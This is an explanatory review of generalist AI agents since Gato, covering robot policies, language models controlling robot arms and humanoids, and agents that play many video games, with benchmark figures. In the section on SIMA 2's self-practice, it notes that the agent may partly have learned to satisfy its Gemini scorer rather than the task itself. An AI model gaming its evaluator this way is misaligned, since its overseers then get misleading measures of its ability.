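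The PaLM-E experiments also measured forgetting. After training on images and robot data, the 12-billion-parameter version lost about 87% of its performance on language-generation tasks, relative to the original language model, while the 562-billion-parameter version lost about 4%. This supports the suspicion that Gato was too small to learn so many tasks without interference, although planning in words is much easier to add to a language model than joint movements are.

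In October 2023 a collaboration of 21 institutions published *Open X-Embodiment*, which pooled more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. To test whether robots could learn from one another, the researchers retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine robot arms and compared them with models trained on one laboratory's data.

In laboratories with little data, the retrained RT-1 had an average success rate 50% higher, in relative terms, than the laboratories' own methods. For robots that already had plenty of data, RT-1 did no better than a copy trained on that robot's data alone, but the much larger RT-2 improved with the mixed data.

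The clearest evidence that skills can transfer between robots came from testing Google's robot on tasks that only a different arm, the WidowX, had demonstrated. RT-2 succeeded 27% of the time with its original data and 76% with the pooled data. When the researchers removed the WidowX recordings from the pool, success fell to 43%. This is the kind of transfer Reed and colleagues had hoped for, but both robots were single arms handling household objects, so the result doesn't suggest that training on Atari games would have helped.

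### A slow model that reasons and a fast one that moves

In October 2024, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, published π0, a policy for several kinds of robot that combines the two ideas. According to *Gemini Robotics*, an online comparison of the two companies' models, π0 builds on PaliGemma, a small vision-language model from Google, and was trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data.

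Its actions are not tokens. A second, smaller network attached to PaliGemma produces a run of 50 actions at once, by a method called flow matching. In training, the software blends the recorded actions A with random noise ε:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network receives the blend and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise towards the real actions. When the robot is operating, the software starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions the network predicts, producing a smooth movement. The software doesn't round the actions into bins, and it can adjust all the numbers to fit one another, which was not possible with the five numbers for Gato's arm.

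Producing actions in sequences also relaxes the time limit that kept Gato small. π0 took about 73 milliseconds to compute a sequence on a gaming graphics card, which would have been too slow for Gato's limit of 50 milliseconds. But a robot that carries out 25 actions at 50 per second doesn't need the next sequence for half a second, though this makes it slower to react.

π0.5, the April 2025 successor to π0, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. In the first stage of training, about 98% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other robots and the web. The model learned to output actions as tokens in that stage, and learned to produce them by flow matching later.

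Other developers separate reasoning from movement more fully. Helix, which the humanoid maker Figure introduced in 2025, has a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It sends its output to an 80-million-parameter network that issues commands 200 times a second. The large model can run slowly because the small one keeps the hands steady between updates, so Gato's size limit applies only to the small network.

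Google DeepMind divides the work between models that can operate separately. In *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, Byrne and Xia (2025) explain that the reasoning model makes a plan and calls an action model to carry out the steps, the way a language model calls a search engine. The action model that Google DeepMind (2025) released alongside it also reasons before acting, so the division isn't strict.

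The split can hurt performance if the supervisor is poor. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had general language models supervise a trained vision-language-action model on a simulated arm. The pair did worse than the action model alone because the supervisors sometimes overruled good movements. Older language models ruined most of the action model's work, while the best recent ones ruined only a little and improved results on tasks the action model couldn't do by itself.

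### Gemini Robotics in a car factory

Google DeepMind's models can now control a wide range of robot bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced an action model that controls an entire humanoid, including its legs, and a smaller version that runs on the robot's own computer. The smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. RoboCat needed a similar number of demonstrations, but the robots this model adapts to can have very different shapes and sensors.

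In November 2026 Parada announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a more dexterous action model. The Chinese outlet 智东西 listed some of its gains over the previous baseline in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Sweeping requires using a tool, which RT-2 had been bad at.

Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and packed them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. A reasoning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

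The 96% comes from a proof of concept. The company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept up with the line, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the figure refers to single parts rather than whole containers, a container of ten would be right only 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time.

The robot also needed more than general training to do the job. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Jeff Cardenas, the head of the company that makes Apollo, credited a few weeks of additional training for much of the performance and said that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. This is still a big improvement on Gato's arm, which managed about 50% with new blocks in a laboratory.

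### What is left of Gato's recipe

Gato's most lasting idea is the use of one policy for several bodies. This was an unusual ambition in 2022, and Open X-Embodiment has since shown that robots can learn from recordings of other robots. Robots also still learn by imitation, although Physical Intelligence and others now add reinforcement learning so that a robot can improve on its demonstrators.

Some later robot models still represent actions as tokens, as Gato did. RT-2 used action tokens throughout, π0.5 used them in its first stage of training, and π0 did not use them. Action tokens suit a language model, which already predicts tokens, but are less suited to fast, smooth movement.

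Developers now rarely train robot policies entirely from scratch, mostly because recorded robot actions are scarce and pretrained models are easy to get. They also rarely include games in the training data. One exception is GEA, a 2024 agent that learned both games and robot control, but it also started from a pretrained multimodal model.

### The case against starting from language

Some researchers think the field is wrong to build robot policies on text pretraining, because text describes objects much better than it describes grip and movement. RT-2 fits this criticism well, since pretraining gave it no new movements.

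The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He doubts that robots will become dexterous by training on visual data, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and researchers have no collection of touch data comparable to the web's text or images. This is as much a problem for Gato as for language models, since neither was trained on much touch data.

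RoboCat offers some experimental support for putting robot data first. Bousmalis and colleagues tried 59 pretrained vision models as alternatives and fine-tuned the best two on each new task with 1,000 demonstrations. Both did very poorly, while RoboCat did well on most of the tasks with 500. But those models were smaller than RoboCat and had not been trained on robot data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a vision-language model trained on thousands of hours of robot data would perform.

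The main alternative is to start from a model that generates video. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) lists these "world action models" alongside vision-language-action models as a standard option. A model that has learned to continue a video of someone pouring tea must have learned something about how hands and liquids move, which a caption leaves out. In early 2026, researchers at Nvidia reported that one such model, DreamZero, generalized to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models. It still has no sense of touch, so it doesn't resolve Brooks's objection. It is also pretrained, so its success wouldn't support training from scratch.

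### General language models at the controls

In the summer of 2026 the sceptics' case looked strong. Berman and colleagues at Anthropic gave several language models direct control of a simulated arm, and the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks. None of the models could make a simulated humanoid stand up from the floor. The researchers paused the simulator while the models generated their commands. Without the pause, balancing a legged robot would have required about 83 commands a second. The models could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, at least 200 times too slow.

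OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) described how an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five attempts it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The robotics company XDOF then ran more systematic tests, in which the model did 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. One would expect a language model to be weakest at tasks with soft materials, so this is evidence against the sceptics.

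Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported on tests in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice episodes per task, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

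It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Household chores went much worse. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

The result conflicts with Anthropic's less directly than it seems to. Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the control method as on the model, and writing code for a robot is very different from setting its joints one command at a time. The practice also differed from Gato's fine-tuning, since these models prepared for the test by writing themselves instructions and programs.

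Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares policies across many benchmarks. In November, it ranked general language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. On the five benchmarks it had followed since the start of 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. However, most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

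In one respect, these language models are closer to Gato than RoboCat or π0 is, because the same network can chat, describe a photograph and control a robot. The dedicated policies lack most of that range, but the language models are slower and more expensive. Toropov's team used GPT-6 Astra to choose a two-armed robot's movements based on camera images. In a test of picking the right object, it succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but the team had to adjust for its delays, and each attempt cost about $5.

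For now, a language model may be more useful as the slower of two models controlling a robot. In an experiment described in Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 shared control of a robot gripper and completed 48% of a set of manipulation tasks.

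## Can one agent now play many games?

One agent can now carry out short tasks on request in many 3D games, including some it never trained on. Most such agents start from a vision-language model, but NitroGen learned from gameplay without a language model, which shows that Gato's method still works to some extent. Generalist agents now outperform earlier specialists on Minecraft tasks, but not in the strategy game StarCraft II.

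On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Oriol Vinyals said he hoped that within five to ten years, people could teach a trained system StarCraft without retraining it, by talking to it and showing it examples. He compared this to one person explaining a task to another, who perhaps asks some questions and then knows what to do.

Vinyals knew how demanding this was because he had led DeepMind's work on AlphaStar, a specialist system that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II. AlphaStar couldn't learn the game by trial and error alone. It first had to imitate 971,000 human games, according to *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play.

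### SIMA plays with a keyboard and mouse

In March 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it was shifting its focus from individual games to a general agent that follows instructions. The agent, SIMA, was meant to do what the user asked rather than get high scores. It saw only the screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It learned more than 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map.

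SIMA had a pretrained image network, but it learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary in its annotated gameplay. It also couldn't reply. SIMA 2, released as a limited research preview in November 2025, has a small, fast Gemini model at its core. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that reads an instruction and recent screen images, then writes text. Software converts part of that text into mouse movements, clicks and presses of 96 keys. The rest can be private reasoning or a reply to the user.

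Most of the training data is recorded human play. In some sessions, one person watched the screen and gave live instructions while another carried them out, so each instruction came before the behaviour it caused, unlike descriptions players add afterwards. Because players don't normally write down their reasoning, a larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

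### SIMA 2 against SIMA 1, people and plain Gemini

SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate across its training environments, which include seven commercial games, and came close to experienced players. It was nearly as good as people at interacting with things and managing objects, but clearly worse at combat and gathering resources.

These results are for short tasks, such as gathering wood, and don't show that SIMA 2 can finish a game. SIMA 2's performance was close to that of people working under time limits, some as short as three seconds. People did better when the team removed the limits.

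The gameplay training was essential. Without it, the Gemini models could discuss these games in detail, but the small one succeeded in only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even after the team had worked on their prompts.

Learning to play also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities, even though the SIMA Team had mixed non-gameplay data into the training to prevent forgetting. Compared with the original Gemini model, it scored 8% lower on a programming test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions. The team calls the losses modest. They are much smaller than the 87% that the smaller PaLM-E lost on language generation, but the drop in science is still noticeable.

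### Games that SIMA 2 had never seen

The SIMA Team kept Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA out of training. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time.

For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the game.

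The team could count only people's first attempts, because people had learned the basic mechanics and layout after two or three tasks. SIMA 2's weights don't change as it plays, and its short memory limits what it can pick up. Minecraft also favours SIMA 2, since Gemini was presumably trained on the large amount of advice about the game on the web. ASKA is a better test because it came out only in 2024.

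Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games hadn't succeeded. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* also quotes him calling real-time play from the screen alone "hard mode". His verdict on the earlier attempts is fair if success means playing a new game without more training, which neither Gato nor the Multi-Game Decision Transformer could do. But the Multi-Game Decision Transformer outscored people across 41 Atari games, so the verdict is a little harsh if learning many games at once counts as success.

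SIMA 2 can get better at a new game by practising. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, it at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them, but it eventually passed them all. Its average score rose above that of people with several hours' experience.

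The same kind of model produced both those scores and the training signal, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. A separate test, in which a person gave the instructions, is more convincing. The agent that had practised got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings than the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

In its announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind acknowledges that the agent still has trouble with long tasks, precise control and complex 3D scenes. Its memory is short because a longer one would slow its reactions, the same compromise that limited Gato on the robot arm.

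### Game-TARS and the unified keyboard

ByteDance Seed's *Game-TARS* (2025) came out a few weeks before SIMA 2 and uses a similar interface. The agent has three basic actions: move the mouse by a certain distance, click a button, or press one or more keys. These work in any game or desktop program, so recordings from all of them can go into the same training set.

Even with a shared keyboard, however, the W key may move a character forward in one game and do nothing in the next. So during the later stage of training, the ByteDance team swapped keys at random and stated the new meanings in the prompt. The model had to read the prompt to learn that, say, X now meant "move forward". In some training examples, the team replaced the written descriptions with short video clips of each action and its effect. The model then had to learn the controls from the clips, a small version of the teaching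 Vinyals had in mind.

Game-TARS started as a vision-language model and continued pretraining on 526 billion tokens, almost exactly as many as Gato used in total. The data included about 20,000 hours of gameplay, along with captions, questions about images, and records of agents doing research and writing code. Some players had spoken their thoughts aloud while playing, and the team turned the recordings of their speech into written reasoning.

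More than 90% of the recorded actions simply repeated the one before. To discourage the copying habit that Yue and colleagues also found in game-playing imitators, the team reduced the weight of repeated actions in the loss:

Loss = −Σₜ (1/2)^(kₜ − 1) · log p(aₜ | everything before it),

where aₜ is the action at step t and kₜ is the number of steps in a row that the player has kept doing it. The first step of a key press has full weight, the next half, and the next a quarter. Holding a key for ten steps counts for just under 2 in total instead of 10.

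With this change, the model's overall accuracy in predicting recorded actions, the usual measure of imitation, fell from 59% to 47%. But its accuracy at the moments when the action changed rose from 12% to 39%, and its success rate in Minecraft combat rose from 15% to 22%.

### How well Game-TARS played

The team tested Game-TARS on more than 800 Minecraft tasks, in starting situations that it hadn't trained on:

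| Kind of task | Best earlier agent | Game-TARS, trained further on games only | Game-TARS, full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring and handling objects | 42.1% | 50.4% | 72.0% |
| Crafting and other menus | 36.7% | 39.1% | 55.4% |
| Combat | 31.9% | 38.1% | 66.1% |

The last two columns can't show how much the non-game data helped, because the two versions started from different vision-language models. In a separate experiment, adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and then adding images, text and records of other kinds of agents raised it further to 72%.

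DeepMind had looked for this kind of transfer in Gato and mostly failed to find it. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since each addition also increased the total number of tokens. But many of the other games were presumably 3D worlds with similar controls, so much more could transfer between them than between Boxing and a robot arm.

Game-TARS did about as well as beginners in games it hadn't trained on. The team chose four browser games and compared the agent's best score in five runs with the best score from at least four people who had never played. The agent won at jumping and flying, but the team paused the games while the model computed its next action and didn't pause them for the people. Game-TARS also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on almost all the maps tested from the shooter Doom, but all three models are now more than a year old.

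Stopping to reason helped in some games and hurt in others:

| When the model reasons | Minecraft success | Doom reward | Score in 2048 | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 986 | 68 |
| At key moments | 63% | 11.5 | 924 | 37 |

Planning helps in the number puzzle 2048, while Doom mostly rewards quick reactions. When the model reasoned constantly, it sometimes stopped because it had wrongly concluded that it had already reached a goal. A single agent for many games therefore has to judge when reasoning is worthwhile, which Gato never had to do.

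### GEA adds robots and apps

Apple and Georgia Tech's Generalist Embodied Agent, or GEA, has a range closer to Gato's. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on robot arms, navigation, household planning, Android apps and video games. The training data includes Atari, BabyAI and Meta-World, all of which Gato also learned. But GEA started from LLaVA-OneVision, an open model already trained on text, images and video.

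GEA writes discrete actions as words, such as "right" or "pick apple". It encodes continuous actions, such as joint movements, with a learned tokenizer that has two lists of 512 entries. The tokenizer picks the entry in the first list that best matches the action, then the entry in the second list that best matches the remainder. Suppose, for simplicity, that the action is a single number, 0.37. If the closest entry in the first list is 0.35, the remainder is 0.02. If the closest entry to that in the second list is 0.018, the two tokens decode to 0.35 + 0.018 = 0.368.

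Two tokens can represent 512 × 512 = 262,144 actions. They encode the whole action, however many joints the robot has, whereas Gato used one token for each number in the action. Szot and colleagues trained a single tokenizer for all the robots by padding shorter actions to the length of the longest.

Training had two stages. In the first, GEA imitated 2.2 million successful episodes. These rarely showed how to recover from a mistake, so in the second stage it also learned by trial and error in three simulated domains:

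Loss = (reinforcement-learning loss) + 0.1 × (imitation loss).

The imitation term kept all the original tasks in the training mixture. The team used PopArt to stop tasks with large rewards from dominating. This method had let one network learn 57 Atari games in 2018.

On Procgen, a set of simple games that generate new levels automatically, GEA reached 44% of the score of experts that had each trained on one game. That was almost 20% higher than an earlier specialist model. GEA did better on CALVIN, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, where it succeeded in 90% of attempts with unfamiliar instructions and backgrounds, close to the best specialist.

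Szot and colleagues found that imitating data from all the domains together worked better than imitating each domain's data alone, whereas DeepMind had found the opposite for Gato on Atari. Szot and colleagues also found that online reinforcement learning, where the agent collects new experience as it trains, worked better than either learning from fixed recordings or repeated rounds of imitation.

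GEA outperformed Gato in many settings, and Szot and colleagues credit this partly to the pretrained model. But GEA also used reinforcement learning and a better tokenizer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pretrained model contributed.

### NitroGen does without a language model

NitroGen is the best evidence that a many-game agent doesn't have to start from a language model. Magne and colleagues adapted a robot policy, removed the part that processed language, and trained the resulting 500-million-parameter network to imitate players. It takes one screen image at a time and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. It still relies indirectly on language, because its image network comes from a family of models trained to match pictures with text.

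NitroGen's training data comes from online videos in which players display a small picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne and colleagues trained a network to read these pictures, and it reached 96% accuracy for buttons. They then covered the gamepad in the training images so that NitroGen couldn't read the player's inputs from it.

To test transfer, the team left one game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned NitroGen on it and compared the result with an identical network trained on that game from scratch. Both had the same amount of data and computation for the new game. On average, pretraining raised the task completion rate by 10% in a game seen from above and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25% gain would raise a completion rate from 40% to 50%.

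In the 3D game, with 30 hours of recordings, the gain was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics. NitroGen had evidently learned skills that many action games share. In the same kind of comparison, Gato's pretraining had seemed to hurt its performance in Boxing. Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on far more varied games, many of which resembled the new one.

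NitroGen can't follow instructions or plan ahead, because it reacts only to what is on the screen. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from showing it more than one past image, which suggests that their tasks rarely required memory. Action games make up most of its training data, and strategy games played with a keyboard are rare. NitroGen is the least suitable of these agents for Vinyals's test, because nobody can explain a game to it.

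### Language models without game training

General language models have improved at games, but it is often hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the software around them. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarizes a paper by Togelius and colleagues. They argue that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and that their successes in famous ones often depend on custom programs that interpret the game, manage memory and carry out actions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* also found that results were sensitive to this software.

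Pokémon shows both the progress and the difficulty of measuring it. Gemini 3 Pro finished *Pokémon Crystal* in 2025 after Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to, according to a post by Zhang listed in Gwern's *‘RL scaling’ directory*. The better model clearly helped, but the game pauses until the player acts, and detailed guides to it are online.

*GameWorld* (2026) tries to make comparisons fairer by running 13 models on the same 170 tasks in 34 games, with a shared scoring program. It pauses each game while the model decides, so the score reflects the quality of the model's decisions, not their speed. Pausing is sensible for comparing models, but it removes what Togelius called "hard mode".

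The sceptics' strongest point is about learning. Togelius and colleagues propose that a general player should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. They say language models cannot accumulate knowledge over long interactions. This is less true now, because the models in Artificial Analysis' humanoid tests carried over notes and code from practice. A similar method might work for games. *Compiled Agency* (2026) applies coding agents to game-AI research, from a simple dungeon game to StarCraft II and Civilization.

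### Could someone teach an agent StarCraft?

Language models can win at StarCraft II under easier conditions. In *Orak* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all four of their matches against a built-in opponent. Software gave the models a description of what was happening in the game, they chose five actions at a time, and the game paused while they decided.

StarCraft II has ten levels of built-in opponent. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists the top three as cheating, for example by getting extra resources, so level 7 is the hardest fair opponent. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a fine-tuned model with only 7 billion parameters won 73% of its games at that level. The model chose the detailed actions itself, whereas an earlier system made only the high-level decisions and left the rest to scripts.

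Planning helps too. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) added a model that predicts, in text, how the game will look after a proposed action, so the agent can revise the action before taking it. This raised the agent's win rate by 30%, 15% and 30% against opponents at levels 5, 6 and 7.

These results are still far below AlphaStar's. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players, and the built-in opponents are much weaker than the players in that league. But Vinyals's hope was about how a system learns, so a system could fulfil it without playing as well as AlphaStar.

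| | Takes instructions in words | Plays from the screen | Plays without pauses | Plays StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Game-TARS | Yes | Yes | Not in its browser-game tests | Not tested |
| NitroGen | No | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Language models in *Orak* | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Most of the necessary abilities therefore exist, but in different systems. SIMA 2 can follow spoken-style instructions, sketches and diagrams in real time, though in games much more forgiving than StarCraft. Memory is probably the biggest gap. Game-TARS can keep a written summary of more than 2,000 past steps, but that covers about three minutes at most at its usual pace of 10 to 20 steps a second. A StarCraft player has to remember what a scout saw much earlier in the match and, if it is being taught, has to remember the lesson in the next match.

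StarCraft has also become a weaker test of teaching than it was in 2022, because language models are trained on so much text about it. If a model plays well after a short conversation, the teacher may only have prompted it to use what it learned in training. A newly released strategy game would be a fairer test.

Vinyals's five- and ten-year marks fall in 2027 and 2032. By 2027, a language model will probably be able to learn a paused, text-based version of StarCraft from a conversation, if it can't already. Teaching one agent to play a full match from the screen at normal speed looks harder, but 2032 now seems a cautious estimate, given how quickly general models learned to control robots in 2026.
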